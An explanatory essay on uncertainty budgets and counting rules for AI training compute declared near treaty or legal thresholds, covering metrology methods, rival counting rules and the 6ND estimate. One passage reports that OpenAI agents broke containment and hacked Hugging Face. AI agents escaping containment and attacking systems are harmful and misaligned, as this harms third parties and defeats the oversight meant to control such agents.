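# Uncertainty budgets for declared AI training compute near a treaty threshold

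## Compute limits, declared figures and what an uncertainty budget is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap this total, because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. Under such a treaty, developers or states would declare how many operations each model took, and a treaty body would compare the declared figure with the limit. No treaty of this kind is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

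A declared figure would be an estimate, because developers generally do not count operations one at a time while a large model trains. Engineers calculate the total afterwards from the model's design, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and may have to reconstruct parts of it from incomplete records. Errors in the estimate hardly matter if it is a tenth of the limit, but at 91% they can determine whether the model is lawful. An uncertainty budget is a table, borrowed from measurement science, that lists each source of uncertainty in a figure, its size, the basis for that size, and how it contributes to the total uncertainty.

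### Operations and the stages of training

A floating-point operation, FLOP for short, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a total. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, and describes how fast a chip works. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example that connects the two. Nvidia's A100 chip can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. (A real run on those chips would take longer, since chips do not sustain the speed on their data sheets. Newer chips would finish much sooner.)

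These models consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Most of the operations come from repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

Developers do this in stages. In pre-training, which has usually been the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers or sequences of actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave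 as assistants. People often group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as post-training.

Data generation is a less obvious stage, in which developers run an existing model to write training material for a new one. Producing this synthetic data can take a lot of operations, even though it changes none of the new model's parameters. Rule sets differ on whether to count data generation and whether to count post-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

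### Why a total of operations serves as a limit

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds begins with scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower error tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, which nobody can do with test results. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's methods. A developer who uses fewer operations to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, so this form of evasion is partly self-defeating.

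Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed limit lets through increasingly capable models. Heim and Koessler therefore thought thresholds should serve as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and should generally not determine on their own which safety measures a developer must take. A treaty that bans training above a fixed number of operations relies much more on the same measurement.

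It also changes how precise the measurement has to be. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method for measuring training compute existed, but they did not consider the exact details critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 10% error equals about 25 days of growth. Their view is reasonable when models jump well past a threshold, but much less so under a ban, where a developer who wants the strongest lawful model has a reason to stop just short of the limit. Declared figures would then probably cluster close enough to the limit for a 10% error to matter.

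### Limits in draft agreements and thresholds in law

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found numerical limits in only four. The lowest limits are in a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three proposals with numerical limits are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

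| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 in total; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |

The highest compute limit among the bans is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft best guesses that need further study. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous capabilities, and because they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Miotti and colleagues also limit computing speed, in FLOP/s, as does Aguirre. This restricts equipment, so it does not require an estimate of the compute used to train any one model.

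Existing laws also set thresholds in FLOP, but with milder consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

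These thresholds depend on developers' own reports. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking reported compute in the EU or under the 2023 US executive order, which required reports above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California relies on companies to disclose evidence about their risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. An official who uses that power to check a compute figure still needs to know how the company calculated it.

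Scher and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates of about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two models whose parameters anyone can download. They describe such models as only slightly above their proposed 10^24 limit, though these estimates are four to five times that limit. The estimate for gpt-oss-120B would have to be five times too high for the model to be lawful under that limit. Under a 10^25 limit, the model would be lawful unless the estimate was too low by a factor of two, and an outsider's estimate could be wrong by that much. A developer with full records should be much more accurate, but one that declares 9.1×10^24 against a limit of 10^25 has room for an error of only about 10%.

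### A public figure without a counting method

Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a statement from Anthropic in December 2026 drew attention. On 4 December, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably fewer. He argued that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that lawmakers should lower it to 10^25, as Anthropic had recommended since June. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarised his argument a day later in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

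McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure for leaving an incident at the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho also reported that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

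The statement originated in a post on X, and its wording had shifted within a day. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, credited the figure to Kaplan's article of the same date and applied it to Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part". A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed to McCandlish's post, which covers "Most of the Claude models we released this year". McCandlish's wording leaves open the possibility that the largest models of the year used more than 10^26.

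Neither IT之家's summary nor the LessWrong discussion gives a counting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified in a further post that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That settles one large question, but it is still unclear whether the total includes synthetic data generation or failed runs, and which number format was used. Nesov, who noted that the format was unknown, had earlier guessed 3×10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit format for the first training of the Claude Opus 4 models. After the announcement, Nesov considered a figure about four times lower, and suggested that Anthropic had trained in a 16-bit format and that several other assumptions had also been off. A careful outside estimate may well have missed by a factor of four, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap comes from the amount of computation and how much from the way it was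 counted.

An earlier assurance from the company had the same gap. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic's position was that its model Sonnet 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". The phrase doesn't specify who would decide this or by which rule. McCandlish's policy argument needs only a rough magnitude, so the gap doesn't weaken it. A treaty declaration would need a number, a rule for what the number includes, and an honest estimate of how wrong it might be.

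### The uncertainty budget

Measurement scientists have a standard procedure for drawing up an uncertainty budget, which comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (2008), usually called the GUM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains the guide for international measurement and standards bodies.

The procedure starts with the measurand, the GUM's word for the quantity someone intends to measure. Its description has to be complete enough that two competent people would set out to measure the same thing. "The training compute of model M" is too vague, while "the number of operations attributed to model M under counting rule R, up to the day of release" comes much closer. If the counting rule is itself vague, two developers could keep perfect logs of identical runs and still declare different totals.

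Next comes a formula that connects the measurand to its inputs, the quantities one can actually look up, measure or estimate. For a total made up of stages the outer formula is plain addition:

total = pre-training + repeated work + synthetic data + fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Each term has its own formula. For example, one way to calculate the pre-training term is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, by each chip's peak throughput (its theoretical maximum rate of computation) and by the chips' utilization (the share of that rate they achieved on the model's own operations).

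Every input then gets a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, which is the doubt about the estimate expressed as one standard deviation. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, the true value has about a 68% chance of lying within one standard uncertainty of the estimate and about a 95% chance of lying within two. Expressing every doubt in the same form lets the developer later combine them into an interval around the total.

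One of the two ways to arrive at a standard uncertainty is a Type A evaluation, which uses statistics on repeated observations. Suppose a developer samples 25 batches from a reinforcement learning run, counts the operations in each, and finds that the counts have a standard deviation of 10%. The standard uncertainty of their average is 10% divided by the square root of the number of batches, or 2%. This is right only if the batches represent the whole run. If the model's answers grew longer during training and every sample came from the first day, 2% would be far too small.

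A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as specifications, earlier runs, published values or the judgement of people who know the system. Suppose the logs of a data-generation job no longer exist, and the engineers can say only that it took between 2×10^22 and 4×10^22 FLOP, and have no reason to prefer any value in that range. For a flat range like this, the GUM's method is to take the midpoint as the estimate and half the width divided by √3 as the standard uncertainty. The entry becomes 3×10^22 FLOP with a standard uncertainty of about 0.6×10^22 FLOP.

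The GUM treats Type A and Type B evaluations alike once both are expressed as standard uncertainties. Type A is not automatically better, since a standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%. Most of the important entries in a compute budget would probably be Type B, because a developer trains a large model once and cannot repeat the run to see how the total varies. A Type B entry is only as good as the knowledge behind it, so for a reviewer the column on how each uncertainty was obtained is at least as important as the column of numbers.

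An uncertainty budget excludes known errors and deliberate misstatements. If the developer discovers that a log left out a cluster whose usage is on record elsewhere, it adds the missing operations, and only the doubt that remains after the correction counts as uncertainty. Deliberate misstatements are excluded because a standard uncertainty describes what an honest declarer does not know, and even a false entry can have a very small standard uncertainty.

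### A hypothetical declaration

In this fictitious example, a developer declares 9.1×10^24 FLOP for a new model under a treaty with a limit of 10^25, which is also the level of the ban that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose and of the EU's threshold. The declaration has four components. The last column shows how much the true value of each component would have to exceed its declared value for the total to reach the limit, if the other components were correct.

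| Component (hypothetical) | Declared, in 10^24 FLOP | Share of total | Excess that would reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.6 | 84% | 12% |
| Repeated work after failures | 0.2 | 2% | 450% |
| Synthetic data | 0.4 | 4% | 225% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 10% | 100% |
| **Total** | **9.1** | **100%** | **10%** |
| Limit | 10 | | |

The margin is 0.9×10^24 FLOP. Pre-training accounts for most of the declared compute, and a 12% error in that line would use up the whole margin. The line is a product of several factors, so a utilization figure that is 5% too low (in relative terms) makes the line 5% too low. That is an error of 0.38×10^24 FLOP, more than two fifths of the margin. The smaller lines would need larger relative errors to use up the margin, but they may also have the worst records, and errors in different lines can add up. If pre-training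 took 6% more compute than declared and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 50% more, the total would be just over the limit.

At this point the developer has only a sum. To turn it into an uncertainty budget, the developer needs to give each line a standard uncertainty and note whether that uncertainty came from repeated data or from other knowledge. The table also covers only the work that someone remembered to list. If nobody entered an abandoned run of 0.9×10^24 FLOP that the counting rule includes, the true total would reach the limit even though every listed figure was correct.

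## Fixing what is counted before estimating it

An abandoned run could raise the hypothetical declaration to the limit only if the counting rule includes such runs. A declared figure therefore has both measurement uncertainty, about how many operations the computers carried out, and what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, about which of those operations the total should include.

Uncertainty about which compute to count can be much larger than uncertainty in estimating it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared two estimates for each of 23 models, one based on hardware use and one on the model's design. The two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study also discusses what total to assign to a model assembled from ten existing models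 that each took 10^25 FLOP. The total is 10^25 FLOP if only the largest counts and 10^26 if all ten count, a tenfold difference without any measurement error.

Doubt about which counting rule applies does not belong in the ± figure. Suppose a developer trains two models from scratch with 6×10^24 FLOP each, knows both totals to within 2%, and merges them into one. If the rule adds the two totals, the merged model counts as 12×10^24 FLOP and is over a limit of 10^25. If the rule takes the larger, it counts as 6×10^24 and is well under. Treating the choice of rule as a flat range from 6×10^24 to 12×10^24 would give an estimate of 9×10^24 with a standard uncertainty of 1.7×10^24, and a probability of around 70% that the model is lawful. But neither rule gives 9×10^24, and the model's legal status is clear under each.

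The wide interval is also flawed because better logs would never shrink it. The choice of rule moves every developer's figure in a known way, so its effect doesn't partly cancel, as random errors do, when a developer adds up many components. A vague rule would also give developers a larger uncertainty that they could use to obscure how much compute they used.

A better approach is to state the rule and, if its text allows more than one reading, compute a total for each, with its own much narrower measurement uncertainty. If every total falls on the same side of the limit, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that model. If the totals fall on both sides, statistics can't settle the question, and the treaty body has to interpret the text.

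### Five general rules

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers checking a model against the AI Act's 10^25 threshold should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A second, narrower rule for models that do not pose systemic risk covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two "training compute" figures, and developers have to use the broader one to check whether it has crossed 10^25.

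This rule changed while the Commission was drafting it. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) excluded research, prototyping and small test runs because they came before the large pre-training run. By July the test had changed to how the work helped, and the European Commission now excludes compute that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it. The exclusions may change again as technology evolves, so a declaration needs to state which version of the rule it follows. A formal technical standard could eventually make the rule more stable, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

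The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists recommendations for measuring training compute in its *Issue Brief*. The brief does not give one overall test for which operations to count, but the reasons behind its recommendations suggest that operations count if they go into the final model and add to its capability.

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are made for that particular model and depend on its current state.

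Their example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, shows why they need the second question. The program learned by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and then trained on the result, which took about 10^11 FLOP. The search changed no parameters, so a rule limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation, even though the program learned from the search's results. Under the second question the search counts, because its results depended on how well the program played at that moment.

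*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) bases the count on the development project instead of the model. It recommends that a developer count all the compute it spends developing the model, including operations that were not needed in theory (such as multiplications by zero), work only indirectly related to training (such as preparing data), and versions it tried and rejected. It exempts free resources that others have released openly and work that only reduces risks to society.

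The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets limits on training runs, which it defines as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The definition includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, and large searches for good training settings if those searches update parameters. Neither the definition nor the limits specify when to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model. A developer that carried out two post-training runs of 0.8×10^23 FLOP each on one model would be under the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP if the runs were counted separately, but 60% over it if they were added together.

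### Cases on which the rules disagree

**Recomputed activations.** During training, passing data forward through the model produces intermediate results called activations, which the computer needs again when it works backward to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time.

The forward pass takes about a third of the operations in an ordinary training step, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the total. That could put the hypothetical developer that declares 9.1×10^24 FLOP over the limit. If its pre-training figure of 7.6×10^24 left out a full recomputation, including it would raise pre-training alone to 10.1×10^24.

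The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation, the Forum on the grounds that it only saves memory and does not make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues count it because the hardware carries it out, and they list its exclusion among the loopholes in the Forum's approach. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines FLOP in terms of the operations done, which also suggests counting it. A literal reading of the two questions from Erben and colleagues includes recomputed activations, because they depend on the model's current state and feed its updates, but the formula that the study recommends for design-based estimates leaves them out.

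The case for excluding recomputation seems stronger here. If it were counted, two developers could train identical models, and the one with less memory would declare up to a third more compute. Excluding it also hides no capability unless a developer labels other work as recomputation. A reviewer who knows the model's design can check for this by calculating how much recomputation is plausible. But a treaty body that relies on chip records might reasonably prefer to count everything the chips did, and could then set the limit a little higher to compensate.

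**Reward models and other auxiliary models.** Developers often train smaller or separate models to help train the main one. A reward model scores the main model's answers, and a value function predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train both, but the principle of Casper and colleagues includes it because the project paid for it.

Erben and colleagues take a middle position. If an auxiliary model is frozen and only scores or compares outputs, the developer counts the compute used to run it for this purpose but not the compute used to train it. If two models improve each other during training, the developer counts the compute for both in full. By that reasoning, a value function that learns alongside the main model from that model's answers would probably count, contrary to the Commission's rule.

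The amounts can be tiny. One example in the study is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One stage of its training, which used a frozen copy of the model to help compare pairs of answers, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, including the copy's share. The original model took about 4×10^25 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much. But that stage was short. In a long reinforcement learning run, training a value function as large as the main model and updated just as often would take about as much compute as the main model's updates.

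**Merged models.** Developers can combine several models by averaging their parameters. The European Commission includes the compute used to train each model's parameters, but this leaves open how to count training that the models share. Suppose two models were built from the same base model, which took 5×10^24 FLOP to train, and each then had a further 1.5×10^24 FLOP of training. Adding the two models' totals gives 13×10^24 FLOP and counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once, for a total of 8×10^24 FLOP. This is surely the better reading, because the base run happened only once. It also avoids the absurdity of counting the same computation several times when a developer averages snapshots from a single run, a common practice that adds almost no computation.

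They also worry that even the correct sum overstates what a merged model can do, because merging tends to give diminishing returns. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes models by joint training. Independently trained models that a developer combines and trains further count as one model, with all the resulting computation. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together count as two. Merging models by averaging, without joint training afterwards, falls between these cases.

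The rules diverge most on models started from existing weights. The European Commission's rule adds the compute used to produce the inherited weights to the new model's total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the models that a developer builds on, so their assembly of ten models counts as 10^25 instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence of anyone doing so, and thought regulators could switch to adding everything if it happened. Switching later might be acceptable for a reporting threshold, but under a treaty that bans training above a limit, the prohibited model would already exist by then.

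Casper and colleagues exempt open weights from another developer, partly because their history is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone already has access to them. They suggest not exempting weights that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero.

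Scher and colleagues avoid having to reconstruct old compute totals by counting any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which has its own, lower limit. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it can restrict large modifications to them.

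**Work done only for safety.** Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the compute count activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage them. Developers would have to give an auditable justification that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques often improve capabilities, and the two are hard to tell apart.

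The European Commission avoids part of the problem by classifying computation by what it does. It exempts tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, because they are purely diagnostic, but it counts safety fine-tuning because that updates parameters. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may authorize specific exceptions, including for safety evaluations, and can let them exceed the limit under supervision. Fine-tuning has usually been a small part of training compute, so exempting safety fine-tuning would rarely protect much work. Near a limit, the exemption would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. The Commission's approach looks easier to apply, and advance permission can cover the rare large safety project.

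These differences can combine in unexpected ways. The table below shows a different invented model from the one declared at 9.1×10^24. Its developer started from the weights of an older model.

| Activity (hypothetical), in 10^24 FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues, older model from another developer with open weights | Casper and colleagues, older model is the developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
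| New training, 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Safety-only fine-tuning, 0.1 | 0.1 | exempt | exempt |
| Recomputed activations, 1.2 | excluded | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training the reward model, 0.3 | excluded | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Training the older model, 3.5 | 3.5 | exempt | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **9.6** | **7.5** | **11.0** |

The rule that starts from "count everything" gives both the highest and the lowest total, depending on who trained the older model. Only the total in the last column exceeds a limit of 10^25. Labels such as "broad" and "narrow" are therefore a poor guide to a particular model's total, and the developer has to calculate it.

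### Permitted omissions

Some rule sets also let developers leave out small items that would otherwise count. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is meant for minor operations inside the model, such as adding constants or rescaling numbers between layers, which are tedious to count and make little difference. The AI Office used the same 5% in its April draft, but the final guidelines have an overall error margin of 30% instead.

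Erben and colleagues go further and would let developers certify that all the techniques they did not report together make up less than 20% of total training compute. Developers would not have to itemize these techniques unless the authority asked. The 20% comes from the gap between the two estimation methods. If their results differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, an 18% difference that Erben and colleagues rounded up to 20%. They argue that anything smaller can't be distinguished from measurement noise. They add that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so even doubling from 2×10^25 to 4×10^25 would change little.

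This makes sense for a threshold that most regulated models exceed by a wide margin. It fails for a declaration of 9.1×10^24 against a limit of 10^25:

- **5% allowance:** 5% of the declared figure is about 0.46×10^24 FLOP, half of the remaining gap of 0.9×10^24.
- **20% allowance:** if the declared figure omits 20% of the true total, it represents only 80% of it. The true total is 9.1×10^24 divided by 0.8, or 11.4×10^24, which is 14% over the limit.

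A developer that used the full 20% would have to declare no more than 8.0×10^24 to be sure of staying under the limit, even with perfect measurements. If it used the full 5%, again taken as a share of the true total, it could safely declare up to 9.5×10^24.

The reasoning behind the 20% also confuses measurement noise with omission. Noise can make an estimate too high or too low, whereas an omission always makes it too low. The two errors can also add up, so an omission matters even when the measurement is poor. If the hypothetical developer left out 20% and its estimate of the rest was too low by a factor of 1.18, the true total would be about 13.4×10^24.

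A developer still doesn't have to count every trivial operation. If it knows that the uncounted items total between 0 and 5% of the declared 9.1×10^24, it can add the midpoint, about 0.23×10^24, and enter a standard uncertainty of about 0.13×10^24, using the method for flat ranges. This corrects for the bias with one line in the budget. A ± figure is appropriate here because the rule includes these items and only their amount is uncertain.

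A drafting slip can matter when a figure is close to the limit. Erben and colleagues want developers to combine their two estimates into one figure. The main text specifies the geometric mean, but an annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is lower. For estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means are about 1.4% apart. At 9.1×10^24 FLOP, the difference is 0.13×10^24 FLOP, or a seventh of the gap to the limit.

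### Narrow or broad rules

The main argument for narrow rules is that developers can follow them. Every additional category needs records, and Erben and colleagues warn that verification makes monitoring more complex and expensive. Some categories may be impossible to attribute properly. If another company's model helped to grade training data, nobody can calculate how much the compute behind that model contributed to the new model's capability. Developers also plan years ahead, and a narrow, stable rule reduces the risk that a project becomes unlawful halfway through.

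A rule that counts every experiment, or the full compute of every merged model, toward a developer's total also discourages research into methods that use a lot of compute today but might prove valuable later. It favours companies that copy published methods over the companies that discovered them.

Casper and colleagues respond that developers will move work into whatever category the rule exempts. Their main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a more capable model whose outputs helped to train DeepSeek-V3. No compute limit applied, so this isn't evidence of evasion, but it shows how small a model can look under a narrow count. Erben and colleagues accept that each definition creates an incentive to design around it.

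To keep the accounting practical, Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset, and would require an itemized report explaining each estimate and exemption. They concede that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later feeds into a model. These grey areas are a more serious problem under a hard limit than Casper and colleagues suggest. If a research programme took 10^24 FLOP and contributed to five models, developers could count the whole amount, a fifth of it or none toward each model. Adding the whole amount to a declaration of 9.1×10^24 FLOP would put the model over the limit, while adding a fifth would not.

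To close loopholes, Erben and colleagues would let the authority require developers to count a particular technique. They also suggest looking for models that perform too well for their declared compute, and using the hardware-based estimate as a ceiling, since it normally includes everything that ran on the developer's chips. These checks could expose a developer that hid most of its training, but probably not one that hid 10%, because benchmark scores don't track compute that closely and the two estimation methods disagree by more than 10%.

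The rule also affects how well anyone can measure the total. Chip records cover all the work on a developer's own machines, but they don't show which technique each operation served. A rule with many exclusions therefore requires the developer to subtract items from the hardware total, and each subtraction adds uncertainty. A very broad rule is also hard to apply, because it covers computation on other companies' machines, for which the developer has no records.

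For a threshold that triggers reports and safety tests, a narrow rule is probably good enough, since the regulator can still learn in other ways about a model that falls below the threshold. A ban makes each exemption more valuable to a developer near the limit, which favours a broader rule. That rule would count the work that shaped the model, including inherited weights and auxiliary models, and exclude only operations that clearly add no capability, such as recomputation. Under either rule, the parties could require developers to list each excluded item with its own estimate. The hypothetical developer would then declare 9.1×10^24 FLOP under a named version of the rule, and list the recomputed activations and any other exclusions on separate lines below the total. If the parties later changed the rule, the treaty body could recalculate past declarations without asking developers to reconstruct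 old runs.

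## Estimating pre-training from the model's design and token count

Once the counting rule is settled, the hypothetical developer must estimate each component. The largest is pre-training, at 7.6×10^24 of the declared 9.1×10^24 FLOP. An architecture-based estimate multiplies the number of operations the model needs to process one token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a public database of AI models, prefers this method to counting chips and hours when the details are known, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

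### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in grids of numbers called matrices. To process a token, the computer multiplies each of these parameters by a number that represents part of the token and adds the result to a running sum. This process, called a forward pass, therefore takes two operations per parameter.

The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* splits it into two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the model's error would change if each parameter changed, which the computer needs for the adjustment. The other finds how the error would change if the matrix's inputs changed, which it needs to continue backward to the layer before. Each takes as many operations as the forward pass. The total is six operations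 per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The approximation became standard after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, which means they leave its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen matrix doesn't need the first backward calculation, but it still needs the second if an earlier layer is being trained. It then costs four operations per parameter instead of six. (If every earlier layer is frozen too, the backward pass can stop before reaching it, and the cost falls to two.)

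N also has to exclude parameters that aren't used to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and 33 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is 3% below a limit of 10^25, and 3.2×10^26 FLOP with all of them, which is 32 times the limit.

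Even the active count can be ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's later model, which uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The first number is lower because most prompt tokens can skip the second half of the network. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position, so tokens presumably go through the whole network and 16 billion is the right figure. With 45 trillion tokens, that gives 4.3×10^24 FLOP, twice what the lower number would give. The model also has 196 billion parameters in a memory that it accesses sparsely. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters don't belong in N.

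### What the formula leaves out

The main omission is attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones in the text. For every token, the model scores each earlier token and then uses the scores to take a weighted sum of information from them. Both steps multiply activations by other activations and involve no parameters, so N does not capture this computation, which grows with the length of the text.

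For a text of S tokens, each step takes up to 2 × S × d operations per layer in the forward pass, where d is the combined width of the attention calculation (usually the same as the width of the model). Two steps make 4Sd, and the backward pass brings this to 12Sd. But a token looks only at what came before it, which on average is half the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generation model, therefore halves the figure. With L layers, the extra cost per token is:

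attention ≈ 6 × L × S × d

For a common model shape, attention adds S/(12d) times the compute given by the simple formula, where S is the context length (the longest stretch of text the model handles at once) and d is the model's width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* therefore treats attention as a relatively small part of the total when the width is more than a twelfth of the context length. That condition is too loose for a declaration near a limit, because at exactly one twelfth, attention uses as much compute as everything else and the true total is double the simple estimate. To keep the omission below 5%, a model of this shape needs a context length of less than about 0.6 times its width.

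The European Commission's guidelines misstate the condition by comparing one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test with a context of several billion tokens, so in practice the test excludes nothing. The mistake probably does little harm under the Commission's 30% error margin, but a treaty body shouldn't copy it.

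The usual evidence that the simple formula works well is Meta's 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, and call the gap small (6–7%, depending on which figure is the base). Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula in most cases, and more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to texts above 100,000 tokens.

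Contexts have since become much longer, but attention has changed too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports training at a context of 64,000 tokens from the start and at one million for the last 11 trillion tokens. In most of the model's layers, each token attends to at most 512 selected entries and the latest 128 tokens, however long the text is. Based on the published dimensions, attention adds about 10^10 FLOP per token in training, or 10%, to the simple formula's estimate. The formula for full attention, applied at 64,000 tokens, would give attention over five times the compute of the rest of the model.

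The indexer, the component that chooses the 512 entries, also uses compute because it scores a large part of the text. By a rough calculation, this adds up to 4% at 64,000 tokens and perhaps a third for documents that fill the million-token context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a chart in which the compute needed to generate a token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens. But the chart counts an 8-bit operation as half an operation and a 4-bit one as a quarter, so a developer can't use it under a rule that counts every operation equally.

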